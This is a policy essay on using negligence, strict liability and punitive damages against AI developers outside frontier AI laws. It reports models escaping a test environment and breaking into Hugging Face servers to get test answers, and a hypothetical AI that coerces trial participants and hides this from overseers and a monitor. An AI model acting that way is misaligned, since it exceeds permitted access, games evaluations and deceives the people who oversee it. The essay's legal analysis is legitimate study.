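# Liability law as a check on hazardous AI developers outside frontier AI laws

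## Which developers frontier AI laws leave out, and how a lawsuit could reach them

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, state judges make most of it and extend it case by case to new activities. It applies to companies that build artificial intelligence as it does to drivers, doctors and factory owners. Frontier AI laws are newer and much narrower. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. All four decide which developers to cover mainly by how much computation went into training the model, and the American states also consider the developer's revenue.

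A company below those thresholds is an uncovered developer. It does not have to publish a safety plan or report an accident to the state, but if it carelessly injures someone, that person can still sue it. People who write about AI policy disagree about how useful the threat of such a suit is against catastrophic risks. Some would make liability the main safeguard, some treat it as a stopgap until regulation is in place, and others see it as a burden that legislatures should limit.

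### Where the thresholds lie

California's SB 53 set the template for American frontier AI laws. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework that covers how it assesses dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft.

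The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two numbers. The three states also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

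The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Act has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or reach to be comparable. No American state has kept a similar power to designate individual models.

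| Law | Compute line | Revenue line for heavier duties | Position in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | over 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million a year | in force since January 1, 2026 | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million a year | takes effect January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
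| Illinois SB 315 | over 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million a year | takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | over 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | none | duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | European Commission |

As of December 2026, only one of the three state laws is in effect: California's SB 53, which began to apply in January (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The other two take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless regards the laws' shared template as a national standard in practice, since the developers of advanced models will operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

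Congress has not passed a comparable law. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and would therefore leave out much the same companies. It would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law in place, according to the same outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and negligence law is generally applicable.

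Victims of an AI accident cannot enforce these statutes. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue on the ground that a developer broke the statute. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory that trains above 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million must report and disclose, but the statute sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. All three acts preserve rights and remedies that exist under other law, including tort suits against both covered and uncovered developers.

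### Four kinds of uncovered developer

California's legislators deliberately left some companies out. In the findings that open the act in AGORA's copy, they express the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. New York has already changed its threshold once. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, as Hunton reported in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment introduced the revenue test.

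The clearest example of an uncovered developer is a small laboratory that trains its own model from scratch with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. American states' frontier AI laws impose no duties on it, but it does have duties in Europe if it offers the model there and used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

A firm that fine-tunes another company's model (trains it further, usually on specialised data) may not be covered even if the result is a frontier model. The California and New York definitions count both the original training run and later modifications towards a model's total computation, but they cover a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to exceed the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6×10²⁵ operations and another adds 5×10²⁵. The result is a frontier model, but on this wording neither company is a frontier developer. The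 Illinois definition omits the phrase about the developer's own computation, which leaves slightly more room for argument, though a court may well read it the same way. The New York act also leaves out firms that only host a model or build applications on it, as *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains.

Distillation has a similar effect. A firm trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, which gives the smaller model some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. None of the three state definitions mentions distillation.

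Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model without the developer's knowledge. Under the state laws, a developer that releases the weights of a frontier model has the same duties as one that sells access to it, and a developer that releases a smaller model has none. Unlike a company that runs its model on its own servers, a publisher of weights cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user after release, so it has to take almost all of its precautions beforehand.

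The last kind is a rich company whose model falls below the compute threshold. Revenue matters only once a company has crossed 10²⁶ operations, so a firm with $100 billion in sales and a model trained on 9×10²⁵ has no duties under any of the state acts. That model would be at nine times the European threshold. Unlike the typical small laboratory, this company can pay a very large judgment, so the threat of a lawsuit affects it differently. The four kinds overlap, since a small firm can, for example, both fine-tune a model and publish the weights.

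### What an injured person has to show

The usual claim against any of these companies is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each to the civil standard of more likely than not.

Duty is usually easy to establish. Tort law imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The victim need not have a contract with the developer or have used its product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* focuses on the largest AI companies, but the duty does not depend on a developer's size or how much computation it uses.

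Breach means that the developer omitted a precaution that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), courts look at the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Courts also often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive proof of negligence, and they give considerable weight to a departure from industry custom. SB 53 does not bind uncovered developers, so a plaintiff suing one cannot cite a violation of it. The plaintiff could still cite custom, since the California findings describe published safety frameworks as an industry best practice among the major developers. A ten-person company would argue that the practices of billion-dollar firms don't determine what is reasonable for it.

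To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness and was a foreseeable result of it. This is harder when a criminal stands between the developer and the victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, after which a bad actor uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that existing law would make the company liable, provided the bad actor could not have created the worm without the model or with a reasonably safeguarded version of it. They also warn that there is little if any case law on general-purpose models, and that courts in different states may reach different conclusions.

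Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises. Bodily injury and property damage readily qualify. Duties to avoid causing emotional or reputational injury are more limited, and a wrong such as election interference may leave no individual with a loss that a court can value in money.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach, because the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The plaintiff must instead show that the case falls into a category where strict liability applies. For AI, the most likely category is abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which are uncommon and stay highly risky even when done carefully. Judges weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. They are generally reluctant to add to the category, and they typically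 do not apply it to a dangerous object that has already left the maker's hands, which makes strict liability harder to apply to published weights.

Under products liability, which holds sellers responsible for defective products, the plaintiff must prove a defect instead of a breach of duty. Some of its rules impose strict liability and others come close to negligence, and the mixture varies by state. The plaintiff must first persuade the court that the model is a product. As of 2024, courts had most often held that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object, though van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question. Plaintiffs often plead several theories together. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, she alleged negligence, product liability and deceptive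 trade practices, and in 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Under any of these theories, the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage.

### How the threat of a suit is supposed to work

A lawsuit comes after the injury. It can prevent one only if the developer looks ahead, estimates what it may have to pay and decides that care is cheaper. That estimate has three factors:

**expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × sum the victims can collect**

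Suppose a company's product has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, for an expected harm of $100,000 a year. If victims win half the time and collect in full, the company's expected liability is half that, or $50,000. A safeguard that removed the risk entirely for $70,000 a year would benefit the public, but the company would lose $20,000 a year by installing it. In general, liability gives a company the right incentive only when the amount it expects to pay matches the harm it expects to cause.

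The formula omits legal fees, bad publicity and the years of distraction that a suit brings, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the prospect of long litigation can itself shape what companies do. It also assumes that the developer has a sensible estimate of the chance of harm. A founder who is sure that the model is harmless will put that chance at zero, and the formula will then give a result of zero.

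The middle factor tends to fail for lack of proof. A person whose bank login is stolen may never discover that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make the same point in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. When attackers use a model to find a software flaw and write the code that exploits it, neither the victim nor the victim's insurer may ever learn that a model was involved. Even a victim who does know may face a chain of developers, fine-tuners and hosts, each blaming the next.

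The company's ability to pay limits the last factor. Victims can collect only what the company and its insurers have, whatever a court awards, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra.

Some harm also cannot be compensated, however wealthy the company is. Judges sometimes cap liability for vast losses because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Money cannot bring back the dead, and nobody could sue after a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed everyone with a claim. In such cases, the damages victims collect are not even a rough measure of the harm.

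In a hypothetical case, a company with $20 million in assets fine-tunes an existing model and publishes the weights. The company and the model fall below every threshold in the table above, so the company has no safety framework on file with any authority and no duty to report incidents. An attacker with no connection to the company downloads the weights and uses the model to cause $200 billion of damage, 200 times the minimum property loss that the state laws treat as catastrophic.

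## The case for strict liability and punitive damages as the main safeguard

The company in that case stands to lose $20 million whether the attacker does $200 million or $200 billion of damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to change tort law so that developers pay for such risks earlier, after small accidents that could easily have been disasters. He would also hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Weil set out the first version of the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the current version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, in 2027.

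### Why Weil puts liability at the centre

His argument starts from what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, but if a terrorist uses the model to build a biological weapon, strangers bear most of the loss. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay for it.

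Governments can tax a harmful activity when they know roughly how much damage each unit does, as with a ton of carbon dioxide. Lawsuits work badly for carbon emissions because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the reverse is true of AI. No tax office could say how much risk a given training run adds, but after an accident people can often trace the harm to one system and the companies behind it.

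Under strict liability, what a company expects to pay depends on how much harm it is likely to cause. A small firm with a dangerous model therefore expects to pay more than a large firm with a harmless one, regardless of compute or revenue. A regulator has to recognise a danger and write a rule for it beforehand, usually knowing less about the model than the people who trained it. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions, because it must pay for the harm they cause. Weil thinks this matters especially because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He argues that regulation is good at spreading established safety practices but poor at getting companies to invent new ones.

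Weil wants legislatures to establish strict liability and punitive damages before the first big case, because companies respond to the liability they expect and judges might take years to settle the rules. He also expects that liability will not be enough on its own. It does little to fund safety research that every company can use, so he suggests prizes and subsidies for that work. In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), he adds that liability is a weak tool against governments, which are often immune from suit.

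### The decision to release a model

Weil objects that negligence does not cover the risk that remains after a developer has done everything a court would require. Judges and juries in negligence cases usually examine the defendant's precautions and seldom ask whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all.

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 million from releasing a model, after paying for every customary safeguard, but the release would still cause strangers an expected $5 million of harm. If a court considers only whether the company took those safeguards, the company owes nothing, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $3 million. To avoid that loss, it would have to find a better safeguard, wait, or keep the model to itself.

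In July 2026, *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* applied the argument to a real accident. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards relaxed. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their isolated test environment, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the answers to the test. Weil points out that a lawsuit should have been unusually easy, because OpenAI had identified itself, had described in a blog post its decision to weaken the safeguards, and could afford to pay. But a plaintiff would still have had to show what reasonable care in containing such a model consists of, and the precautions that failed were not obviously careless. OpenAI had forbidden this conduct in a written specification, trained the models to follow it, and tightly restricted the test environment's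 network access.

Weil sees this as the kind of remaining danger that justifies strict liability for blasting rock or keeping wild animals. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case and uses nuclear waste as one of its comparisons. A victim of a small laboratory would probably be in a worse position than Hugging Face, which analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events without finding out which model had attacked it. Hugging Face learned that from OpenAI five days after disclosing the attack.

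In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. On a view like his, a developer breaches its duty by releasing a model that a prudent company would have withheld, whatever safeguards the developer added. The company in the example would then lose, because the $5 million of expected harm outweighs the $2 million of benefit.

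A plaintiff making that argument would want evidence that careful developers sometimes hold a model back. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that accepted practice among frontier developers already includes a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risks are unacceptable, and it relies on a federal risk-management framework that suggests preparing one. This would help the plaintiff, but a jury would still have to decide that the company should have acted on such a plan. The paper's argument also assumes a developer with the money to train a frontier model. A ten-person firm that fine-tunes someone else's model could say that the framework was never meant for it.

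Ramakrishnan's other reason for preferring negligence is that it takes better account of benefits to outsiders. Suppose that releasing the same model also gives $6 million of benefits to people who pay the company nothing, such as researchers who download the weights. Total benefits are then $8 million against $5 million of harm, so the release leaves the public better off. A court applying negligence could count the researchers' gain and find the company not liable. Under strict liability, the company would still expect to pay $5 million to earn $2 million, so it would not release the model.

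Weil would rather have governments pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, than subsidize developers in a poorly targeted way by letting them injure strangers without paying for the harm. This is sound in principle, but it helps a small publisher of free model weights only if that publisher receives the funding.

To decide whether a release was negligent, a court has to weigh the model's risks against its benefits to everyone. Under strict liability, the developer does that weighing, and the court only has to find that the activity caused the harm and is subject to strict liability. Weil considers strict liability easier to apply for this reason. The punitive damages he proposes reduce this advantage, because a jury must estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

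Courts have not yet decided whether AI development is an abnormally dangerous activity, as blasting is. Strict liability is for uncommon activities, and Weil reasons that training a frontier model is uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources. The argument is weaker against a firm that cheaply fine-tunes a published model, because many others do the same.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

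Even under strict liability, a company can lose no more than it has. Weil proposes making the company pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked when a smaller accident brings it to court and it can still afford them.

He illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and an AI system that monitors it. Some participants fall seriously ill and sue. The deployers were lucky that the system revealed its dishonesty over something so small. They could not have been confident beforehand that it would, since they presumably believed the system was safe.

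The formula for what each plaintiff should receive, as given in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which explains the 2024 draft of his article, is:

**S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)**

- **S** is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- **N** is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be too large to compensate, judged at the time the defendant trained or deployed the system.
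- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total expected harm from the conduct that the defendant could afford to compensate.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury. It measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against that injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
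- **EA** is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In Weil's clinical trial example, each of 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm, so CP is $100,000 and CT is $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. All the injuries are alike, so EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. Each participant receives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million), or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. The company pays $2.01 billion in all.

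The elasticities affect how punitive damages are divided when the injuries differ. Suppose the system also made billing errors that cost other customers $10 million, and that preventing those errors would do little to prevent deception, so their elasticity is 0.2, compared with 1 for the participants' injuries. CT is now $20 million and the average elasticity is 0.6. The participants receive about $16.7 million each in punitive damages, or $1.67 billion together, and the billing customers share about $333 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the people whose injuries were a sign of the dangerous fault. The awards add up to N if the average elasticity is weighted by each injury's damages.

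### Putting a number on the risk

Juries routinely estimate compensation, but N and the elasticities are harder to estimate. Weil would have experts build up N from separate routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would use tests to estimate how likely the model is to be capable of it and how likely it is to take that route if it can, then multiply the two probabilities by the harm. The sum across routes would be a minimum, since the experts will have missed some.

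Suppose they find a 2% chance that a model can guide someone through making a pandemic virus, a 5% chance that it would do so if it could, and $1 trillion of harm if it did. The expected harm from this route is 0.02 × 0.05 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If they also find a 20% chance that the model can attack the power grid, a 1% chance that it would do so if it could, and $500 billion of harm if it did, that adds another $1 billion.

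These totals are very unstable because the probabilities are small. One expert might put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100, which makes N $10 billion, and another might put it at 1 in 100,000, which makes N $10 million. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check either estimate against. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the jury must also assign it a dollar value. Weil would charge a company that created a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction one millionth of that value.

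He answers that a jury needs only a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached with the information the developer had or should have had. He also argues that every policy for reducing AI risk has this problem, since a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must make it earlier, without the jury's knowledge of how the system failed.

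The last advantage is smaller than it sounds. N is the risk at the time the developer trained or deployed the system, so on Weil's account the accident should not lead the experts to raise their probabilities. It can only help them choose which routes to examine. He hopes that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, will develop the methods. An uncovered developer may have run no such tests before release, in which case the experts would have to start from nothing after the accident.

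### When there is no warning

The scheme depends on near misses, which Weil also calls warning shots, and he accepts that it would fail for any catastrophe unlikely to be preceded by one. The clinical-trial system revealed its dishonesty over a small matter, perhaps because it had narrow goals or little awareness of its situation. A more patient system might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do much more. A person who downloads a model to make a weapon may also give no sign before using it. In Weil's judgement, there is no strong reason to think such cases are likely.

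When warnings come only some of the time, the company's expected payment will match the risk only if the awards are large enough to make up for the occasions when nobody gets to sue. Weil's formula achieves this if CT means the harm expected beforehand, as he defines it. A 10% chance of $10 million of harm is an expected harm of $1 million, and dividing by $1 million instead of $10 million makes each award ten times larger. But he also writes that finding CT means estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done, and the clinical-trial figures follow that method. The two methods give the same answer only if the near miss was certain to happen.

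| Chance of the near miss | Total punitive award if CT is expected harm | Total punitive award if CT is actual harm | What the company expects to pay, using actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |

If awards are based on expected harm, the company's expected payment is always $2 billion, but at low probabilities few companies could pay the award itself. Basing awards on actual harm makes them easier to pay but weakens the deterrent. These figures assume that victims always win, and if they won half the time, the awards would have to double.

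A company could also respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, Weil called this a potential "Goodhart problem", referring to the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He relies on his formula to counter this. If the company halves the number of injured participants without reducing N, the remaining 50 receive $40 million each and it still pays $2 billion. The elasticities direct most of the money to the injuries that are hardest to prevent without also reducing the larger danger.

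He acknowledges a gap in this defence. A company that prevents every compensable accident has no plaintiffs and pays nothing for N. A company that only makes accidents rarer also gains if juries use actual harm. In the table, cutting the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% saves the company $180 million, even if the catastrophic risk stays the same.

Preventing small accidents at least helps the people who would have suffered them, whereas concealing them helps only the company. Ramakrishnan warns that the fear of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and the prospect of a $2 billion award on top of $10 million in compensation would make disclosure very expensive. Since N includes the risks that a developer *should* have known about, a company could not reduce it just by refusing to run tests. It could still settle quietly with the injured participants,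 and a developer not covered by the frontier AI laws has no duty under them to report the accident.

### What American courts may award

Under long-standing tort doctrine, a plaintiff can win punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil expects that few victims of AI accidents could prove either. He would drop the requirement, so that a developer could owe punitive damages for negligence, or under strict liability without fault. State judges created the requirement, and they or a legislature can change it.

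However, a state cannot change the federal Constitution, and the US Supreme Court has held that due process limits punitive awards. The Court gives most weight to how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was, which fits badly with punishing a developer that took reasonable care. It also compares the award with the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Each participant in Weil's clinical trial would receive 200 times their compensation in punitive damages. At nine times, the 100 participants together would receive $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion that is supposed to reflect the risk.

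The Court has allowed a much higher multiple. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions if it had succeeded. Plaintiffs in a near-miss case would rely on this decision, because their actual harm was also small compared with what might have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm weighed against a punitive award is harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $1 trillion loss in Weil's example would have fallen on people who were not plaintiffs.

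Weil acknowledges that courts have resisted high multiples on due process grounds, but notes that some precedents support high multiples. His main reply is that punitive damages exist to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, and that catastrophic risk is a clear example. That is a good reason for a court to want his rule, but it does not overcome *Philip Morris*. A statute could help with one of the Court's concerns, fair notice of the size of a possible penalty, but it could not authorise juries to punish a company for endangering people outside the lawsuit. This seems to be the hardest objection to the proposal to meet unless the Supreme Court changes its mind.

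### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose the hypothetical company with $20 million in assets had run the clinical trial and the court had ordered it to pay $2.01 billion. After it paid the participants $10 million in compensation, it would have $10 million left, or half of one percent of the punitive damages. An award of this size would be a serious matter for the rich company whose model falls just below the compute threshold, but it adds little to the threat that compensation already poses to a small laboratory. The line between compensable and uninsurable harm also depends on the company. A $50 million accident is an ordinary expense for a very large developer but more than the company with $20 million could pay.

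Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk he gave that February, describes requirements that would scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither buy a policy nor persuade investors to put up enough capital could not deploy the model. After the Hugging Face accident, which happened during internal testing, Weil argued that the requirement should apply from internal deployment or even earlier. He accepts that some risks are uninsurable because they are too large or too likely to affect many policyholders at once.

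Weil describes compulsory insurance as a bit of a hybrid between liability and ex ante regulation. For a small developer it would be mostly regulation, because a public authority would have to decide which models need a policy, find the companies that deploy without one, and stop them. Victims may also be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no substantial assets in their country. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that one is feasible.

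Weil also says that lawsuits cannot address every harm from publishing a model's weights. If terrorists used a modified version of an open model from Meta to build a biological weapon, he thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if the published model helped rival laboratories catch up, prompting a leading company to hurry, and that company's next system caused an accident, no court would trace the harm back to the publisher. He says some direct regulation of open-weight releases may therefore be warranted.

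## The case for negligence law as a stopgap until regulation arrives

Weil would build AI governance around lawsuits and add regulation where they fail. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if they had to choose between tort law and an administrative regulator, they would probably choose the regulator. But the United States had little regulation of frontier AI and no certain prospect of more, while tort law already applied, so they proposed using tort law as a stopgap. They left open how much of that law should be negligence and how much strict liability. Ramakrishnan favours negligence in a 2026 article but argues that no liability rule will be enough.

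Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even after a regulator arrives. Companies can lobby one agency more easily than they can influence judges across fifty states. A jury can also find a company negligent even if it obeyed every regulation, because compliance is normally evidence of care, not a complete defence.

Their doubts about relying on lawsuits alone go beyond proof and the company's ability to pay. Most claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades, so judges have few chances to say what care an AI developer owes. Liability also leaves each company to act on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose twenty firms could each fine-tune the same published model into a capable hacking tool, and nineteen think the tool is too risky to release. The twentieth, with the lowest estimate of the danger, releases it. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this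 to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who has overvalued the item. The problem gets worse as more firms become able to build a model, and far more firms can fine-tune a published model than can train one at the frontier. A regulation can require the same precautions of all twenty firms, whatever each believes about the danger.

### Why negligence

Products liability applies only when a company sells or otherwise distributes a product. Ramakrishnan points out that an AI model can injure strangers in many other ways. An employee may steal the weights, or a developer may give a copy to an outside tester without vetting the tester's staff, one of whom passes it to a terrorist. A company may also lose control of a model it uses only internally, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. Negligence covers all of these cases because the duty of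 care comes from creating a risk, however it arises. On theft, he cites a 2008 Florida decision that someone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill.

Negligence law also applies to developers that publish weights with no commercial motive, whereas products liability almost certainly does not. Courts could stretch products liability to cover such releases, but it holds everyone in the chain of distribution liable for a defect. A hobbyist who built an application on a released model might then be liable for a flaw the original developer missed. Under negligence law, the hobbyist would be liable only for their own carelessness.

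The argument from third-party benefits applies to individual answers as well as the decision to release a model. Suppose a model's advice on safe doses of a common medicine is worth $3 million a year to the public. The developer earns only $200,000 from it, and a few users will harm themselves with the information, at an expected cost of $1 million. A strictly liable developer would train the model to refuse the questions. Under negligence, it could let the model answer, since the public benefit exceeds the expected harm.

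Weil's remedy, a subsidy for models that benefit outsiders, would not help here. The developer would collect the grant whether or not the model discussed medicine, so it would still save $1 million by having the model refuse. Only a subsidy for medical answers would change that, and Ramakrishnan doubts that legislatures will enact anything so detailed. His objection applies less to developers that publish their models' weights. Users can easily remove a published model's refusals, so the developer's main decision is whether to publish at all, and a grant for publishing affects that decision.

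Negligence liability also rewards care when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. An accident would ruin a strictly liable company however careful it had been, while a company sued for negligence has some chance of escaping liability if it can show it took good precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters inside the company too, because a general counsel can tell executives that matching or exceeding the industry's best practice gives them some protection against ruin. Under strict liability the lawyers cannot make that argument, and more of the decision falls to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk. A ten-person firm probably has no general counsel, although an investor or outside lawyer might make the same point.

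Under one proposal, judges would fill gaps in existing negligence law. A developer generally has no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent might recover nothing. Judges would extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious legal wrong if a person did it. They would also let some plaintiffs reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness when a model has plainly malfunctioned.

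### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Suppose a small company is deciding whether to test its new model's ability to break into computer networks. If it runs the test and the model does well, it has a document showing the danger. After an attack, a victim's lawyer could use that document to argue that the model was capable of contributing to the attack and that the company knew the risk, which could support punitive damages. If the company never runs the test, the lawyer has less evidence.

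Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic substances, where manufacturers have had the same reason to avoid research into their own products. Market pressure already discourages companies from looking for bad news, and the threat of a suit adds to it. Evidence of diligence can help a defendant, which gives companies some reason to investigate. But makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also face agencies that can demand safety information or recalls, which offsets some of the temptation to stay ignorant.

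The same incentive affects how a developer releases a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, it has no such logs, and victims will find it harder to prove that an attacker used its model. The riskier method of release is therefore safer for the company in court. A negligence suit partly corrects this, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability has no such correction.

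In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested strict liability for certain risks as one way to make companies less reluctant to create records of their own carelessness, since plaintiffs would not have to prove it. They also suggested requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or making such work count in a developer's favour at trial. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would at best partly solve this problem and might make it worse. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that its model caused the harm would become more damaging, because the plaintiff would no longer have to prove fault as well.

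An uncovered developer has less to offset this incentive, since it can skip the tests without breaking a frontier AI law. It can also defend its ignorance more easily in court by arguing that it could not afford the tests a large laboratory runs.

However, a small firm has less to fear from the record. If compensation already takes all of its $20 million, a document that adds $100 million in punitive damages costs it nothing more, so the document matters mainly in accidents where the firm could afford the compensation. A rich company whose model falls just below the compute threshold has the worst incentives, because it has a great deal to lose and the state acts don't require it to look for hazards. The cost of testing probably deters many small laboratories more than fear of the results.

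When a small firm fails to learn about its model's dangers, public knowledge may also suffer less than when a frontier company does. Ramakrishnan worries most about frontier companies because they hold so much of the expertise needed to understand new dangers. Other laboratories may already have tested a more capable model than the small firm's, and outside researchers can examine weights that anyone can download. But their findings would come too late to recall the weights, and outsiders can't examine a model that a firm fine-tunes and keeps private.

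Lawsuits sometimes also bring out information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Plaintiffs have a reason to uncover such details because they help show fault and increase damages. But a firm with no safety staff would have no internal objections to uncover.

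### Gambling to stay in business

While fear of a record affects a developer before an accident, Ramakrishnan identifies a danger that arises after a large one. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take on riskier work in the hope of earning enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Since a case can take years to reach judgment, the company may have plenty of time to take such risks.

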